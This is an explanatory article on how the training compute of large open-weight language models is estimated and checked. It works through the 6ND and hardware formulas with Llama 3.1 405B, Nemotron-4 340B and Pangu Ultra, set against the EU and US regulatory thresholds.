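# Open-weight language models trained near 1e26 FLOP, and how their training compute is known

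## What training compute measures and why 1e25 and 1e26 matter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the largest dense language model that anyone can download and that has a published training compute figure. (A dense model uses all of its parts on every piece of text.) Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the figure as 3.8e25 (3.8 × 10^25) FLOP, which is a little over a third of 1e26.

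Epoch AI, a research group with a database of over 3,700 AI models, estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP. That makes it the obvious candidate for an open model above 1e26, but xAI had still not opened it a year after Musk promised to, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 1e25 FLOP. In the United States, the 2023 executive order on AI and, later, California's frontier-model law set theirs at 1e26 FLOP.

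### What goes into the count

FLOP counts total operations, but it is easily confused with speed because chip makers quote performance in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at 9.89e14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format, the value Denain and Wu (2026) use for their cost estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. One H800 running constantly at this peak would need about 3,200 years to perform 1e26 FLOP.

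Counting conventions can change a compute figure by a factor of two. Chips often multiply and add in a single fused step, and a developer who counts each step as one operation will report half as many as one who counts the multiplication and addition separately. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, treats each fused step as two FLOP. It doesn't adjust for number format, so 8-bit and 16-bit operations count the same, even though chips can run 8-bit operations faster. Denain and Wu put the H800's 8-bit peak at 1.513e15 FLOP per second, about 1.5 times its 16-bit peak.

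A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training is all other training, in which the developer tunes the model to follow instructions, match human preferences, and improve at particular skills such as coding. By convention, training compute means pre-training compute alone unless a figure is marked as including more.

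An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* distinguishes this from a fully open release, which also includes the source code, training data and methods. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, came with weights and code but no training datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Grok 2 counts as open-weight even though, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, xAI's terms forbid using it to train other large models.

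An outsider estimating training compute can count an open-weight model's parameters from its weights, but can't tell from them how many tokens the developer trained it on. For the token count, outsiders depend on whatever the developer chose to disclose.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model has parallel blocks in its layers, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total. Each layer has eight experts and the router picks two, so each token passes through about 13 billion parameters. Compute depends on these active parameters, so Mixtral needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, although the computer running it has to hold all 47 billion in memory.

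The difference is very large for the largest models. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, gives 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has well under half as many total parameters and was trained on almost the same number of tokens, but its pre-training took nearly thirteen times as much compute because it used all 405 billion parameters for every token.

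Meta chose a dense design to keep training stable. Many of the large open-weight models released in 2026 instead activate only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, activates 55 billion of 1.1 trillion (Amazon, 2026). Some developers put both numbers in the model's name. For example, the 375B-A23B model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute.

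### The two formulas

Most estimates of training compute rest on one of two multiplications. The first is the 6ND rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 1e11 × 2e13 = 1.2e25 FLOP, just past the European threshold. To reach 1e26 the developer would need about eight times as much of N and D combined, for instance 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens.

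Training compute depends only on the product of model size and amount of training data, so a model half the size trained on twice the text has the same training compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

The second formula starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

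Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other; Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. A developer that runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation would use about 3.5e25 FLOP. Reaching 1e26 at that rate would take nearly 290 days. The 100-day total would be 2.6e25 at 30% utilisation and 4.3e25 at 50%, so an outsider who assumes 40% and has everything else right can still be off by about 25% in either direction.

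Developers also use this formula for planning. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team behind a Korean mixture-of-experts model started with 512 Nvidia B200 chips and about 70 days, calculated the FLOP available, and designed the model to fit.

The 6ND rule estimates how much arithmetic the model required, and the hardware formula estimates how much the machines performed. The two estimates should roughly agree for the same run. When both are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count the model's operations, since the hardware formula usually requires guessing utilisation.

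### Why forecasters follow it

Training compute describes very different models with a single number that is easy to convert into chips and money. At 40% utilisation on H800s, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, that costs between $105 million and $210 million, which limits who could have trained such a model.

Compute also roughly tracks capability. Within a family of models built the same way, benchmark scores rise with training compute along a fairly regular curve. The relation is loose across families but still strong enough that Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from scores.

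The third attraction of training compute is that its growth has been steady enough to extrapolate. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) catalogued 81 models above 1e23 FLOP and calculated that, if training compute kept growing fourfold each year, the top models would pass 1e26 during 2024. That was slightly early. In Epoch AI's later list of models above 1e25, the first with a numerical estimate over 1e26 is Grok 3, from February 2025. The training compute of the largest open-weight models grew faster than the catalogue might have suggested. In April 2024 the downloadable model with the most compute was Falcon-180B, at 3.8e24 FLOP, and less than four months later Llama 3.1 405B had used ten times as much.

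This growth complicates laws that set a fixed threshold, because more models cross it every year. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI has projected how many notable models will pass each level.

### What it leaves out

The most serious omission from a FLOP count is probably algorithmic progress, since developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of compute. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that changes in architecture, data and training recipe improved scaling efficiency about 2.5 times between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports Amazon's estimate that Ergo has 19.6 times the compute efficiency of Kimi K2's base model on code kept out of training. Both multipliers use Kimi K2 as the baseline, but they are otherwise hard to compare. Amazon built Ergo for software work and measured it on code, so its figure may be much higher than a general one would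 be. Even the smaller multiplier is enough to make FLOP comparisons across years unreliable. If it holds, a 2026 model trained with 4e25 FLOP could match one trained with 1e26 FLOP using the 2025 recipe.

Training compute also doesn't measure data quality. Llama 3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2, and Meta attributes its gains to better and more varied data as well as greater scale. The flagship Llama 3 model used almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2, but because the data also improved, comparing the two models can't show how much of the gain came from compute.

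A model can improve a great deal after pre-training without its pre-training compute figure changing. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open developers had spent two years making fast progress on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and on using more compute when a model runs, while barely increasing the scale of pre-training. Epoch AI declines to infer training compute from the scores of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they spend extra compute on each answer.

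Finally, the count covers only one successful run. It leaves out smaller experiments, synthetic data generation, and models that the developer trains but never releases. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs, including post-training, made up 9.6% of total spending on research compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is shaky because about 40% of its training total comes from a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher. Still, a developer that reports a 4e25 FLOP run may well have paid for several times that much compute while developing the model.

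### How firmly a figure is known

The most reliable compute figures come from the developers themselves. Meta published one for Llama 3.1 405B, and Inflection AI reported 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2. A developer may have estimated its figure with the 6ND rule, as an outsider would, rather than measured it, but it at least knows the inputs.

A figure calculated from published inputs is nearly as good. Epoch AI calculated 1.8e25 FLOP for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B from its parameter count and dataset size. The comparison between Kimi K2 and Llama above uses the same kind of calculation, which gives Kimi K2 about 3e24 FLOP. Errors come mostly from the inputs, for example when a developer gives the size of its dataset but not how many times the model went through it.

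The weakest grade is a figure inferred from indirect evidence, such as cluster size, an executive's remarks, a reported cost or test scores. Epoch AI estimated 1.1e25 FLOP for Mistral Large from the known cost of training and a cloud provider's chip prices. Epoch also estimates compute from benchmark scores, and when it checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

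Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by confidence, with each label meant as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. These intervals are wide relative to the gap between the two legal thresholds. A "Likely" estimate of 3e25 is compatible with anything from 3e24 to 3e26, so the model could have crossed both thresholds, one, or neither.

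The labels describe the expected error and do not always match the kind of evidence. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 marks its estimate of 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok 2 as high-precision, though the estimate rests on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. Under the grading above, it is an inference. The release of the weights did not change that, because the download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, gives the size of the files (about 500 gigabytes) and instructions for running the model, but no token count.

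## The Llama 3.1 405B run and its published figure

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta did publish a token count, along with almost everything else an outsider needs to check the compute figure.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, alongside two smaller models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains most of the training figures. The chip time is in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, a page of facts that accompanies the download and covers all three sizes. Meta's launch post has only round numbers: over 15 trillion tokens and more than 16 thousand chips.

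| Quantity | Published value | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8e25 FLOP | Paper |
| Parameters | 405 billion | Paper and card |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | Paper (the card has "15T+") |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s | Paper |
| Speed per chip while training | 380–430 trillion FLOP per second | Paper |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | Paper |
| Chip time, 405B model | 30.84 million GPU-hours | Card |
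| Chip time, all three models | 39.3 million GPU-hours | Card |

(A GPU is the kind of chip that does the training arithmetic, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour.)

The run's compute is not remarkable by 2026 standards, as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is twelve times as high. But nobody has since released a dense model with a larger published figure, and Meta disclosed enough detail for engineers to keep using the run as a reference. *MLSYSIM* (2026) describes a simulator of training hardware that its developers tested against Meta's numbers, and the industry group MLCommons uses pre-training of the 405B model as one of its MLPerf speed tests. Meta moved to mixture-of-experts designs with its next generation, including the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth.

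The main thing Meta held back is the training dataset, so nobody outside the company can count the tokens. Meta's paper does describe the data filters and gives the mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open each model is, is therefore too harsh in objecting that the paper has nothing about the data.

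### How the run used its chips

The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta had to split the model across chips. Eight chips in one server shared the arithmetic of each layer. Sixteen such servers each held some of the layers, and text passed through them as on an assembly line. Meta used 128 of these sixteen-server groups, which worked on different text at the same time and pooled their results after every step, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

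With 8,192 chips, Meta achieved 430 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 43% utilisation. When it doubled the number of chips, it kept the amount of text per step at about 16 million tokens, so each group of chips had half as many sequences to keep its pipeline full. The speed per chip fell to 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 41%. In the last part of training, Meta used sequences of up to 131,072 tokens and also had to split each sequence across chips, which lowered the speed to 380 trillion, or 38%.

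*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Meta engineers, confirms the 400 and 380 trillion figures. It also reports that Meta raised the number of chips in steps during training. Multiplying the maximum of 16,384 chips by the length of the run would therefore overstate the chip time.

### Checking the figure against the tokens

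The 6ND rule gives:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.79e25 FLOP

This agrees with the published 3.8e25 so closely that Meta probably calculated its figure the same way. The check rules out an arithmetic error, but it can't confirm the token count.

The training schedule offers a rough check on the token count. Meta planned for the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to decline over 1.2 million steps. After a brief start with smaller steps, each step used about 8 million tokens until the model had seen 2.87 trillion, and about 16 million after that. The full schedule would have covered about 16.3 trillion tokens, so a run of 15.6 trillion would have ended about 96% of the way through. These numbers come from the same paper as the token count, but an invented or mistyped count would be unlikely to fit them this well.

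It is less clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens cover all of pre-training. Meta describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of 8,000 tokens, followed by a stage that extended the window to 128,000. That later stage used about 800 billion tokens. If these are additional to the 15.6 trillion, the total is 16.4 trillion, the number given in *The State of the Art Is Open*, a newsletter write-up of the release. The 6ND rule then gives 4.0e25 FLOP. The published figure therefore either covers all of pre-training or leaves out the last 5%.

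### Checking the figure against the GPU-hours

The card's GPU-hours are a better test, because a company gets them from records of machine use and not from multiplying parameters by tokens. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. At that speed, the hours for the 405B model alone would have yielded:

30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 = 1.10e26 FLOP

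At peak throughput, the chip time Meta used would have provided more than 1e26 FLOP. The published 3.8e25 is 35% of that, a normal utilisation for a large run. If Meta had trained on twice as many tokens as it disclosed, utilisation would have had to reach 69%, far above anything it reported. If it had trained on half as many, utilisation would have been only 17%, which would be hard to explain.

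That still leaves a gap between 35% utilization and the reported 38–43%. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, 3.8e25 FLOP takes 26.4 million GPU-hours, which is 4.4 million fewer than the model card lists.

Most of the difference is probably lost time. Meta measured utilisation while the model was training, but the GPU-hours presumably kept accumulating when it wasn't. During one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly and 47 for planned work such as software upgrades. After a stop, training has to resume from the last saved copy of the model. Meta says effective training time was more than 90% of elapsed time, so stoppages could account for up to about 3 million GPU-hours.

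The two percentages may also be based on different operation counts. The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Nvidia's operation count for this model includes attention and comes to 2.17e16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the rule gives. Utilisation figures usually include attention too. If Meta's do, the chips performed about 4.1e25 FLOP, which takes 28.7 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP per second. That is 93% of the hours on the card, which is consistent with an effective training time of "higher than 90%", so lost time and attention together would be enough to explain the gap.

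There are other candidates, though, because the card defines the hours only as "the total GPU time required for training each model". Meta branched a coding specialist off the main run and trained it on another trillion tokens. If this branch was full-sized, it took 2.4e24 FLOP and about 1.7 million GPU-hours. The card's total may or may not include the branch or the six rounds of post-training. The card links to a methodology, but mrchrisadams pointed out in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, a question on the model's discussion page, that the linked paper appears to be about Google.

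The smaller models suggest that the hours may cover more than uninterrupted pre-training. Assuming 15 trillion tokens each, the same division gives about 25% utilisation for the 70B model (7.0 million GPU-hours) and only 14% for the 8B model (1.46 million). Meta may have tuned the small runs less carefully, or experiments and restarts may make up a larger share of their hours. Estimating compute from GPU-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation would overstate the 8B model's compute nearly threefold, but the 405B model's by only about 16%.

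A more inclusive count would give somewhat over 4e25 FLOP, which is the same order of magnitude as the published figure and well short of 1e26.

### How Meta chose the size

Meta set the compute budget first, then chose the model size and amount of training text to fit it. Many combinations use the same compute, so Meta looked for the one that gives the best predictions by testing at small scale and extrapolating to the full budget.

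It chose a series of budgets between 6e18 and 1e22 FLOP. At each one it trained models of different sizes, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters over the whole series, and measured how badly each predicted text it had not seen. Plotted against model size or token count, the errors at one budget form a U, because models that are too small and models that get too little text both do worse. Meta fitted a parabola to each U and took the bottom as the best split for that budget. It then fitted a power law through the bottoms:

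best number of tokens = A × C^α

where C is the compute budget, A = 0.29 and α = 0.53. An exponent slightly above one half means that tokens should grow a little faster than parameters. With ten times the compute, this law recommends about 3.4 times the tokens and 2.9 times the parameters.

Finally, Meta extended the line to 3.8e25 FLOP, which is 3,800 times the largest experimental budget.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND |
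|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted optimum | 402 billion | 16.55 trillion | 41 | 3.99e25 |
| What Meta trained | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.79e25 |

Meta's published formula, with A = 0.29 and α = 0.53, gives an optimum of about 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP, not the 16.55 trillion Meta predicted. An exponent of 0.538 would give the predicted figure, so Meta may have cut off the third decimal instead of rounding it. The mismatch mainly shows how sensitive a long extrapolation is to the exponent, since adding 0.008 raises the recommended number of tokens by more than half. By the 6ND rule, Meta's predicted model size and token count would also take 5% more compute than the 3.8e25 budget.

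The U-shaped curves flattened as the compute budgets grew, so a large model that misses the best split by a little should lose hardly any quality. This meant Meta could adjust the model's size for practical reasons. Chu and colleagues report that the design originally had 128 layers, and that Meta removed two because the first and last servers in the training pipeline had more work than the others. Based on the dimensions in the paper, those two layers would have held about 6 billion parameters, twice the difference between the predicted size and the final one.

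Meta also used the small runs to forecast test scores. It related compute to the probability a model gives to correct answers, then related that probability to the share of questions the model gets right, adding older Llama 2 models to cover the upper range. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the finished model's score. This is some evidence that the extrapolation held, but it doesn't test the choice of model size.

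Under the same law, a dense model trained with 1e26 FLOP would have about 630 billion parameters and see about 28 trillion tokens. This split is the best one for training compute alone. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then takes less compute. Meta did this with the 8B model, which it trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

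### How retelling changed the numbers

Notebookcheck's *Meta unveils biggest, smartest, royalty-free Llama 3.1 405B AI*, published the week the model was released, has the correct compute figure but says that Meta trained the model on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is the number the scaling law recommended rather than the number Meta used. The article also attributes the 39.3 million GPU-hours and the carbon emissions of all three Llama 3.1 models to the 405B model alone. A reader who calculated utilisation from those hours would get 27% and might conclude that Meta used its chips inefficiently.

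The figure of 39.3 million GPU-hours appeared again in December 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.3 70B. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted it from the new model's card as the time used to train that model. Training a 70B model on 15 trillion tokens in that many GPU-hours would mean a utilisation below 5%. Meta's earlier card lists 7.0 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 70B. This error seems to be Meta's, because it put a cumulative total on the card of a single model.

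Pre-training took longer than 54 days, although that figure keeps being repeated. It comes from Meta's report of interruptions during a 54-day "snapshot" of pre-training. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, described this as a 54-day training run, and Jordan, in a guide to distributed training, writes that Meta trained the model in 54 days. Even without a single stop, 16,384 chips running at 400 trillion FLOP per second each would perform only 3.1e25 FLOP in that time, less than the published figure. The GPU-hours on the model card equal 78 days on 16,384 chips, and the real run must have been longer because Meta used fewer chips for part of it. Meta engineers writing for @Scale (2024), an engineering conference, say that it took "a period of months".

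Jordan also takes the H100's 16-bit peak to be 1,979 trillion FLOP per second and calculates that one chip would need about 609 years for the whole training run. Nvidia gives that speed for the 8-bit format. With the 16-bit peak, the answer is about 1,200 years. Using the 8-bit peak by mistake would halve an estimate of utilisation, and would double an estimate of compute based on the reported 41% utilisation.

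Some mistakes originate with Meta. Its table of interruptions attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected ones to faulty GPUs but gives the share as 30.1% instead of 35.3%, and Data Center Dynamics copied the wrong percentage. The paper gives the length of the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero, as 40 million tokens. That would be fewer than three steps, so Meta probably meant 40 billion. Chu and colleagues date the release of the 405B model to April 2024, when only the two smaller models came out. *MLSYSIM* describes the chips as connected by InfiniBand, but Meta used that type of network for the smaller models and Ethernet for the 405B model.

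None of these errors changes the compute figure, but the wrong token count, the combined GPU-hours, the 54 days and the doubled peak speed could mislead someone estimating it, because each is an input to one of the two formulas. Meta published the inputs to both formulas, so these errors are easy to catch because they make the two results inconsistent. For most other models, outsiders have the inputs to at most one formula.

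### Why descendants don't count as new runs

Many large open-weight models have "Llama" and "405B" in their names. Meta's licence lets people modify Llama 3.1 405B and train other models on its outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama". The name therefore shows a model's origin but not how much compute its makers used.

Some models derived from Llama 3.1 405B involved no further training, so they add nothing to the training compute. For example, Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* is a repackaged version whose weights are stored with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines.

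Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights, usually on a small amount of text. Fine-tuning the 405B model on 1 billion tokens would use 2.4e21 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the original run. Pruning removes parts of a model and then retrains what is left to recover some of the lost quality. Cutting the model to 250 billion parameters and retraining it on 100 billion tokens would take 1.5e23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the original run. Each of these models owes its abilities to the same 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta spent on the original run, so Epoch AI lists the 405B model as one entry and doesn't count its variants and fine-tunes separately.

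Distillation is different because the new model starts with weights of its own. It learns from a larger model's outputs, often by matching the probabilities that the larger model gives to each possible next token. Meta pre-trained Llama-3.2-1B, from the same family, using such probabilities from the 8B and 70B models, as *AdditiveLLM* (2025) describes. *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 5.4e22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, from 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. That is about 1/700 of the 405B run. The figure is right for the size of the 1B run, but it leaves out the compute used to train the two larger models and to run them to produce the probabilities, so it understates the compute it took to get a 1B model that good.

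A model derived from Llama 3.1 405B could in principle reach 1e26 FLOP if someone continued pre-training for long enough. Getting there from 3.8e25 FLOP would take about 25 trillion more tokens, over one and a half times as many as Meta used to train the original.

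## Calculating compute from parameters and tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND rule gives almost exactly the compute figure Meta published. Most developers of dense models don't publish a compute figure, so the rule often gives the best estimate available for their models, and it matters how far off that estimate can be.

### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. When a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. A toy layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, so it takes 12 FLOP per token. A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

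This forward pass ends in a prediction of the next token. The training software then works back through the layers from the error in that prediction. At every layer, it calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, which determines how to change the parameter. It also calculates how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, which it uses in the calculations for the preceding layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token.

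The total is 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP. The software also updates the parameters, but only once per step. A step in a large run covers millions of tokens, so the extra compute is negligible.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this count to compare training runs of very different sizes. It assumed that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, and it left out a smaller term for attention.

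Developers often calculate their own figures this way. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), the data company DatologyAI gives 1.8e22 FLOP for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.8e22 for one with 8 billion, each trained on 1 trillion tokens, and both figures equal 6ND exactly.

### What the rule leaves out

The 2N count covers only multiplications by parameters, but attention also multiplies numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from other tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this adds 2 × layers × sequence length × width FLOP per token in the forward pass, where sequence length is the number of tokens being compared and width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Including the backward pass triples this amount.

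Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens:

3 × 2 × 126 × 8,192 × 16,384 = 1.0e11 FLOP per token

The rule's own 6N is 2.43e12 for this model, so attention adds about 4%.

Nvidia's operation count for the same model, which helped explain Meta's GPU-hours, adds about 9% to 6N. The difference probably comes from how each count treats later tokens. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, on average half the sequence, and Kaplan and colleagues' term matches that halved count. Counting every pair doubles the term to 8.4% of 6N, close to Nvidia's number. Software that skips comparisons with later tokens does roughly the amount of work in the halved count.

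In a model of standard proportions, the ratio of attention compute to parameter compute is the sequence length divided by 12 times the width, so it is small for wide models and short sequences. At 131,072 tokens, attention in Llama 3.1 405B would take 1.6e12 FLOP per token, two-thirds as much as the parameters do. Long sequences add little to the total, however, because developers usually train on them only near the end. Even if Meta had used the full length for all 800 billion tokens of its long-context stage, attention in that stage would have taken 1.3e24 FLOP, or about 3% of the run.

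**Embeddings.** Researchers also differ on which parameters to count in N. A model's embedding table stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and looking up an entry takes no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N partly for this reason, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). The choice matters a lot for small models. One 283-million-parameter test model has about 82 million parameters in its input and output tables, so leaving them out would lower the compute estimate by 29%. For the largest dense models, the difference is at most a few per cent.

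**Recomputed activations.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Redoing the whole forward pass would add another 2N per token, raising the chips' work from 6ND to 8ND. Training compute normally excludes this work because it only repeats earlier calculations. But if a developer's utilisation figure includes it, a hardware estimate based on that figure will be up to a third higher than 6ND.

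The rule handles repeated data correctly as long as D is the number of tokens the model processed, not the number in the dataset. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) counts a collection of 270.7 billion tokens five times in its data table, as 1,353.5 billion. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B for one and a half passes over its data, up to 6 trillion tokens. Using the size of that dataset, about 4 trillion tokens, would underestimate the compute by a third.

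The 6ND estimate leaves out post-training by convention, which probably makes little difference for models from 2024. The omission may matter more for newer models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning, where the model has to write attempts at a problem (about 2 FLOP per parameter per token) before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between training small models on chess games and reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If large language model developers followed the same pattern, 6ND would miss a growing part of the total. But a computer can check chess moves exactly, and these models are thousands of times smaller than the ones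 discussed here, so I wouldn't use the 32% as an estimate for anything else.

### Nemotron-4 340B

Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, about a month before Llama 3.1 405B, with a licence that lets anyone use and modify the weights. Nvidia chose the size so that the model would fit on a single server with eight H100s when stored at 8 bits per parameter.

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives both the parameter count and the token count. The model has 331.6 billion parameters plus 9.4 billion in its embedding tables, and Nvidia trained it on 8 trillion tokens and then on 1 trillion more. Most of the last trillion tokens were text the model had already seen, with more weight on the better sources, so the dataset is again smaller than D.

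6 × 341.0e9 × 9e12 = 1.84e25 FLOP

Leaving out the embeddings gives 1.79e25. Both round to the 1.8e25 in Epoch AI's list.

Nvidia also describes how fast the hardware ran during the first 8 trillion tokens. It increased the number of chips twice as it increased the amount of text per step:

| H100 chips | Sequences per step | Seconds per step | Utilisation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 768 | 10.3 | 42.4% | 200 billion |
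| 3,072 | 1,536 | 10.3 | 42.3% | 200 billion |
| 6,144 | 2,304 | 8.0 | 41.0% | 7,600 billion |

Each sequence has 4,096 tokens, so a step in the last row covers 9.4 million tokens. Training on 7.6 trillion tokens takes about 805,000 steps, or 75 days at 8 seconds per step. At 41.0% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 6,144 chips perform 1.61e25 FLOP in that time. The first two rows bring the total to 1.69e25 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives 1.64e25 FLOP for the same 8 trillion tokens. Attention adds 2% to 4% for this model, which can account for the difference.

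This check is weaker than the one for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published total GPU-hours, but Nvidia published only seconds per step, so the number of steps has to be calculated from the token count. An error in the token count would therefore change both results by the same proportion. The check does confirm the compute per token, and it gives a plausible length for the run. If the last trillion tokens were processed at the same speed as the earlier ones, the run took about 96 days and 13 million GPU-hours, not counting stoppages. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours, including at least some lost time, for about twice as much compute.

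### Pangu Ultra

Huawei's Pangu Ultra is much closer to the European threshold. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei trained this dense model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens: 12 trillion of general text, 0.8 trillion weighted towards mathematics and code, and a final 0.4 trillion with many worked questions and answers.

6 × 135e9 × 13.2e12 = 1.07e25 FLOP

That is only 7% above 1e25, so whether the model passes that threshold could in principle depend on what is counted. According to Huawei's paper, the model has 94 layers and a width of 12,288. It should then have about 130 billion parameters outside the embedding tables and 134 billion with them, slightly fewer than the rounded 135 billion. Using 130 billion gives 1.03e25 FLOP, and including attention would add about 3%. The model therefore passes 1e25 on any reasonable count, provided the reported number of training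 tokens is right.

Huawei's own comparison supports the figure. It puts Pangu Ultra's training compute at about 29% of Llama 3.1 405B's, which comes to 1.1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same number and marks it as high-precision.

Huawei trained the model on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips and reports a utilisation of over 52%, well above Meta's 38–43% and Nvidia's 41–42%. But its paper doesn't give the chips' peak speed or the length of the run, so outsiders can't use the hardware formula to check the compute estimate.

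Huawei's account of how it reached that utilisation is consistent with the rest of the training recipe. It divided the chips into 128 sets, each holding a full copy of the model, and split each copy into eight stages that text passes through in turn. Some stages are idle at the start and end of every step. Each copy processes 16 of the 2,048 sequences in a step, so the standard formula gives an idle share of 7 ÷ (7 + 16), or about 30%. Huawei then divided each stage's work into six smaller pieces so that later stages could start sooner, which reduces the idle share to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%. Both results match Huawei's reported values to within rounding. This change brought utilisation to about 43%, and Huawei attributes the rest of the gain mostly to overlapping communication with arithmetic and merging small operations. These calculations don't verify the 52% utilisation, but the 6ND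 compute estimate doesn't depend on it.

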